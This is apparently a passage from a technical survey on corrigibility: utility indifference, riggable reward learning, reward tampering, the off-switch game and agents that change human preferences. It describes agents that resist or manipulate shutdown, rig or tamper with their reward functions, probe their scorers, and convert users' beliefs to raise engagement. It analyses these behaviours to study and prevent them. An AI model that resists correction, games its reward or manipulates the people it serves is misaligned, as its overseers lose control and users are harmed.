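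The next table gives our own example. In normal operation, the agent receives a reward of 10 if it leaves the button alone. It can also give up 1 unit of reward to make shutdown less or more likely. The last three columns show its expected utility for different shutdown rewards.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility in normal operation | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 20 |
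|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Make shutdown less likely | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Make shutdown more likely | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by making shutdown less likely if the reward for shutting down is below 7.75, and more likely if it is above 10.25. It leaves the button alone only between those values, and the range narrows as the agent loses less reward by interfering. If interfering reduces its reward by 0.1 instead of 1, the range is 9.775 to 10.025.

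*Utility indifference*, a technique proposed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward automatically. After the agent's first action a, shutdown is worth U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. In the table, the three actions would be worth 10, 9 and 9, and the agent would leave the button alone.

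But Soares and colleagues prove that this version of the technique causes two other problems. An indifferent agent won't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that shutdown still works, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever it loses in a failed shutdown. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, for example, it has no reason to make the machinery stop when someone presses the shutdown button.

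The agent also acts as though nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to link the button to bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because it assumes the button won't be pressed and so the coin must land heads. The agent therefore prefers this arrangement, even though it doesn't make heads any more likely.

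Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. They also found that the requirement that the agent preserve its shutdown behaviour conflicts with the requirement that it otherwise maximise U_N. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), described earlier, resolves this conflict by ranking deference and access to the off switch above the task.

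### When the agent can steer what it learns

An agent that accepts every revision may still affect what the revisions contain. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while they maximise it. In this framework, a learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. The paper defines two properties that such a process should have.

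The process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent only discovers facts that its environment μ already determines. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every history,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The learning process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over the histories that might follow, is the same whatever policy the agent adopts. Otherwise, it is *riggable*.

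In their running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker would earn a reward of 10 under the banker goal, and becoming a doctor would earn 1 under the doctor goal.

| What the parents would answer | Kind of learning process | Effect of the child's choice of parent |
|---|---|---|
| The same career, but the child doesn't know which | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
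| Either career with equal probability, independently of each other | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice can change the answer but not the odds |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows it | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother because the banker goal is easier to satisfy. The child would still ask her if doing so lowered its reward by 1 under both goals, since 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead an agent to accept this kind of loss after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, while no unriggable process can.

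An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal becomes for its opponent to win. Each color is still the goal with probability one-half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Uninfluenceable processes rule this out. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

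Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example in a small gridworld, treating the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would have said "doctor", a standard agent avoided asking either of them. It remained officially undecided, took the banker's reward and expected to score 4.9, but scored −0.1 under the correct goal. A second agent, which followed the answer the mother would have given if the agent had used a fixed policy of going to her, scored 0.9.

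That second agent illustrates their general repair. An instruction to maximise whatever reward somebody writes down in an hour's time is riggable, because the agent can influence what that person writes. The agent can't influence what they would have written if nobody had switched it on, so an instruction to maximise that reward instead is uninfluenceable.

This is a problem for interactive revision, because Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The rule in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 3 is an example, because the attributes the agent chooses to raise and lower affect which proxy it gets next.

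This did little harm in the recommender, where the agent was efficient and increased each proxy in turn. But an agent that planned across revisions might give up some of its current score to get an easier proxy later, and the theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

### A causal analysis of reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams to find out which designs give an agent a reason to interfere with its reward. Arrows show which variables can affect which others. An agent can have an instrumental reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that variable, to the reward it optimises. A chain shows only that the incentive may exist, but without one the agent has no such incentive, however capable it is.

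A standard agent's actions can affect its future reward function, which in turn affects its future rewards. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which the user wants the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also reach squares that change the function directly. The next table compares a standard agent with four alternative designs.

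| What the agent optimises | Possible incentive concerning its reward function | Best behaviour in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | To change the function so that it pays more | Makes both objects count, then collects both |
| Its current reward function, allowing for the effect of revisions on its later actions | To preserve the function | Avoids correction and collects rocks |
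| Its current reward function, planning as if no revision will come | None | Accepts correction and collects diamonds |
| The reward the user intends, which it infers from the user's feedback | To get more informative feedback | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
| The reward the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | To learn what that reward would have been | Collects diamonds |

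The second and third designs use the same reward function and differ only in how they plan. An agent that takes future revisions into account predicts that a corrected version of itself will stop collecting rocks, so it counts correction as a loss. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change doesn't predict this loss, and it acts on each new function once the revision is made.

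Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one design for every purpose. An agent that ignores future revisions is easy to correct, but it won't protect its reward function from accidents. An agent that infers the intended reward, or the one the user would have set, can prepare for several possible objectives, which may make it more careful about side effects. But it can also ignore a real correction. For example, an agent that infers the intended reward may dismiss good feedback as uninformative if its model of how feedback relates to that reward is wrong.

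Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest an agent that both learns the intended reward and plans as if nobody will ever change its learning process. If the process begins to cause problems, the user can replace it without resistance from the agent, even with one that outputs the current reward function.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that its value depends on the state of the world, not on which function is in force. For an agent that plans for revisions, they also assume that changes to the function reveal nothing about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might change the function to see how the user reacts.

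An agent may also tamper with the information that reaches the reward function. This is a particular concern for full-state reference, because an objective that depends on every attribute needs accurate readings of all of them. One proposed solution is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world, which it needs to keep accurate to plan. This works only if the designers can interpret those beliefs and the agent has no incentive to change the model that produces them. None of these designs helps the designers specify a good reward.

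### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

In the designs that infer the intended reward, correction is useful information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show in *The Off-Switch Game* when this makes deference worthwhile. A robot that aims to maximise a human's utility has a plan, but is uncertain of the plan's value to the human, U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

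A rational human allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0. So letting her decide is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The next table uses our own numbers, with a good plan worth 10 and a bad one −10.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acts at once | Switches itself off | Lets a human who never errs decide | Lets a human who errs 10% of the time decide |
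|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

When the robot is 95 per cent confident in its plan, it does better to act at once than to defer to a human who errs 10 per cent of the time. With these equal stakes, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that its plan is bad. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

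They derive a more general condition for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, the robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

The derivative π′(U) measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's value, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive. Its incentive to defer therefore weakens as it becomes more certain or the human becomes less discerning. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot chooses plans badly, and the loss is greater when it has many to choose from.

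*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, because the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a broader game in which a person sends the robot a command together with their preferences.

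The original game has only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to avoid shutdown until it had consulted them. The game also assumes that the robot is uncertain about the objective itself, not just about how to achieve it. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a system has the mistaken objective of maximising people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The system would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but because it doesn't doubt the objective, it would still resist people who wanted to stop it from drugging anyone.

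### Changing what the principal wants

All of these designs treat the principal's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider agents that can change those preferences. In their model, a person's reward function R_θ depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can affect θ.

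In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate this at −100 at first, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at 100. If the system scores each step by Bob's rating at that moment, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him. Commercial recommender systems that learn from clicks use roughly this objective when they optimise long-term engagement.

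Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences isn't safe either. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, even if he begins to change his mind. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts at each step | Main weakness |
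|---|---|
| The person at that moment | Rewards changes that make the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Gives no weight to earlier objections to being changed |
| The person at the start | Can lock in the initial preferences |
| The person as they would have been without the AI system | Gives up on helping preferences improve and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person at that moment, if the system leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
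| The person at that moment, with no regard for later steps | Limits the system's abilities and can still reward immediate influence |
| One version of the person that somebody has chosen as correct | Requires somebody to make that choice |
| Every possible version, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | May permit only inaction |

If the recommender's agent persuaded the designers to care only about revenue and engagement quality, (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) would become the best feasible state by their new standards. The designers would then approve it at every later check. Revision can't correct this kind of influence, because revision relies on the judgement that the agent has changed. But a ban on all influence would be too strict, since some systems, such as educational assistants, are useful partly because they change people.

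### Which agents have a reason to interfere?

The agent's incentive to resist or steer a revision depends on how far ahead it optimises. In the monthly example, an agent that plans for only one month loses 10 points by preventing the revision and gains nothing. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of problems in which the agent can permanently change a person's preferences. If the change raises the long-run average reward above the best average possible without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

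But short horizons don't remove every incentive. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and damages users' trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon may show more of it than one that plans ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Training a new agent on each objective also weakens the incentive, as long as each agent's reward depends only on what happens before the next revision. Wolf and colleagues, for instance, restarted some language models from the original model in every round, and no model earned reward for what happened in later rounds. An agent has more reason to resist revision if it stays in use through many revisions and optimises results across all of them.

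Whether the agent exploits revisions may also depend on its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, naturally take revisions into account, while the related Q-learning naturally ignores them. Their own analysis covers only incentives that come from the reward, not different goals a trained model may have acquired.

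METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July incident seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their scorer worked.

An agent with a short horizon or fresh training can still find the behaviour most similar to the old one that a correction allows. Even a new agent with no incentive to influence later revisions searches for the highest score under its current objective, which includes any errors that the last correction missed.
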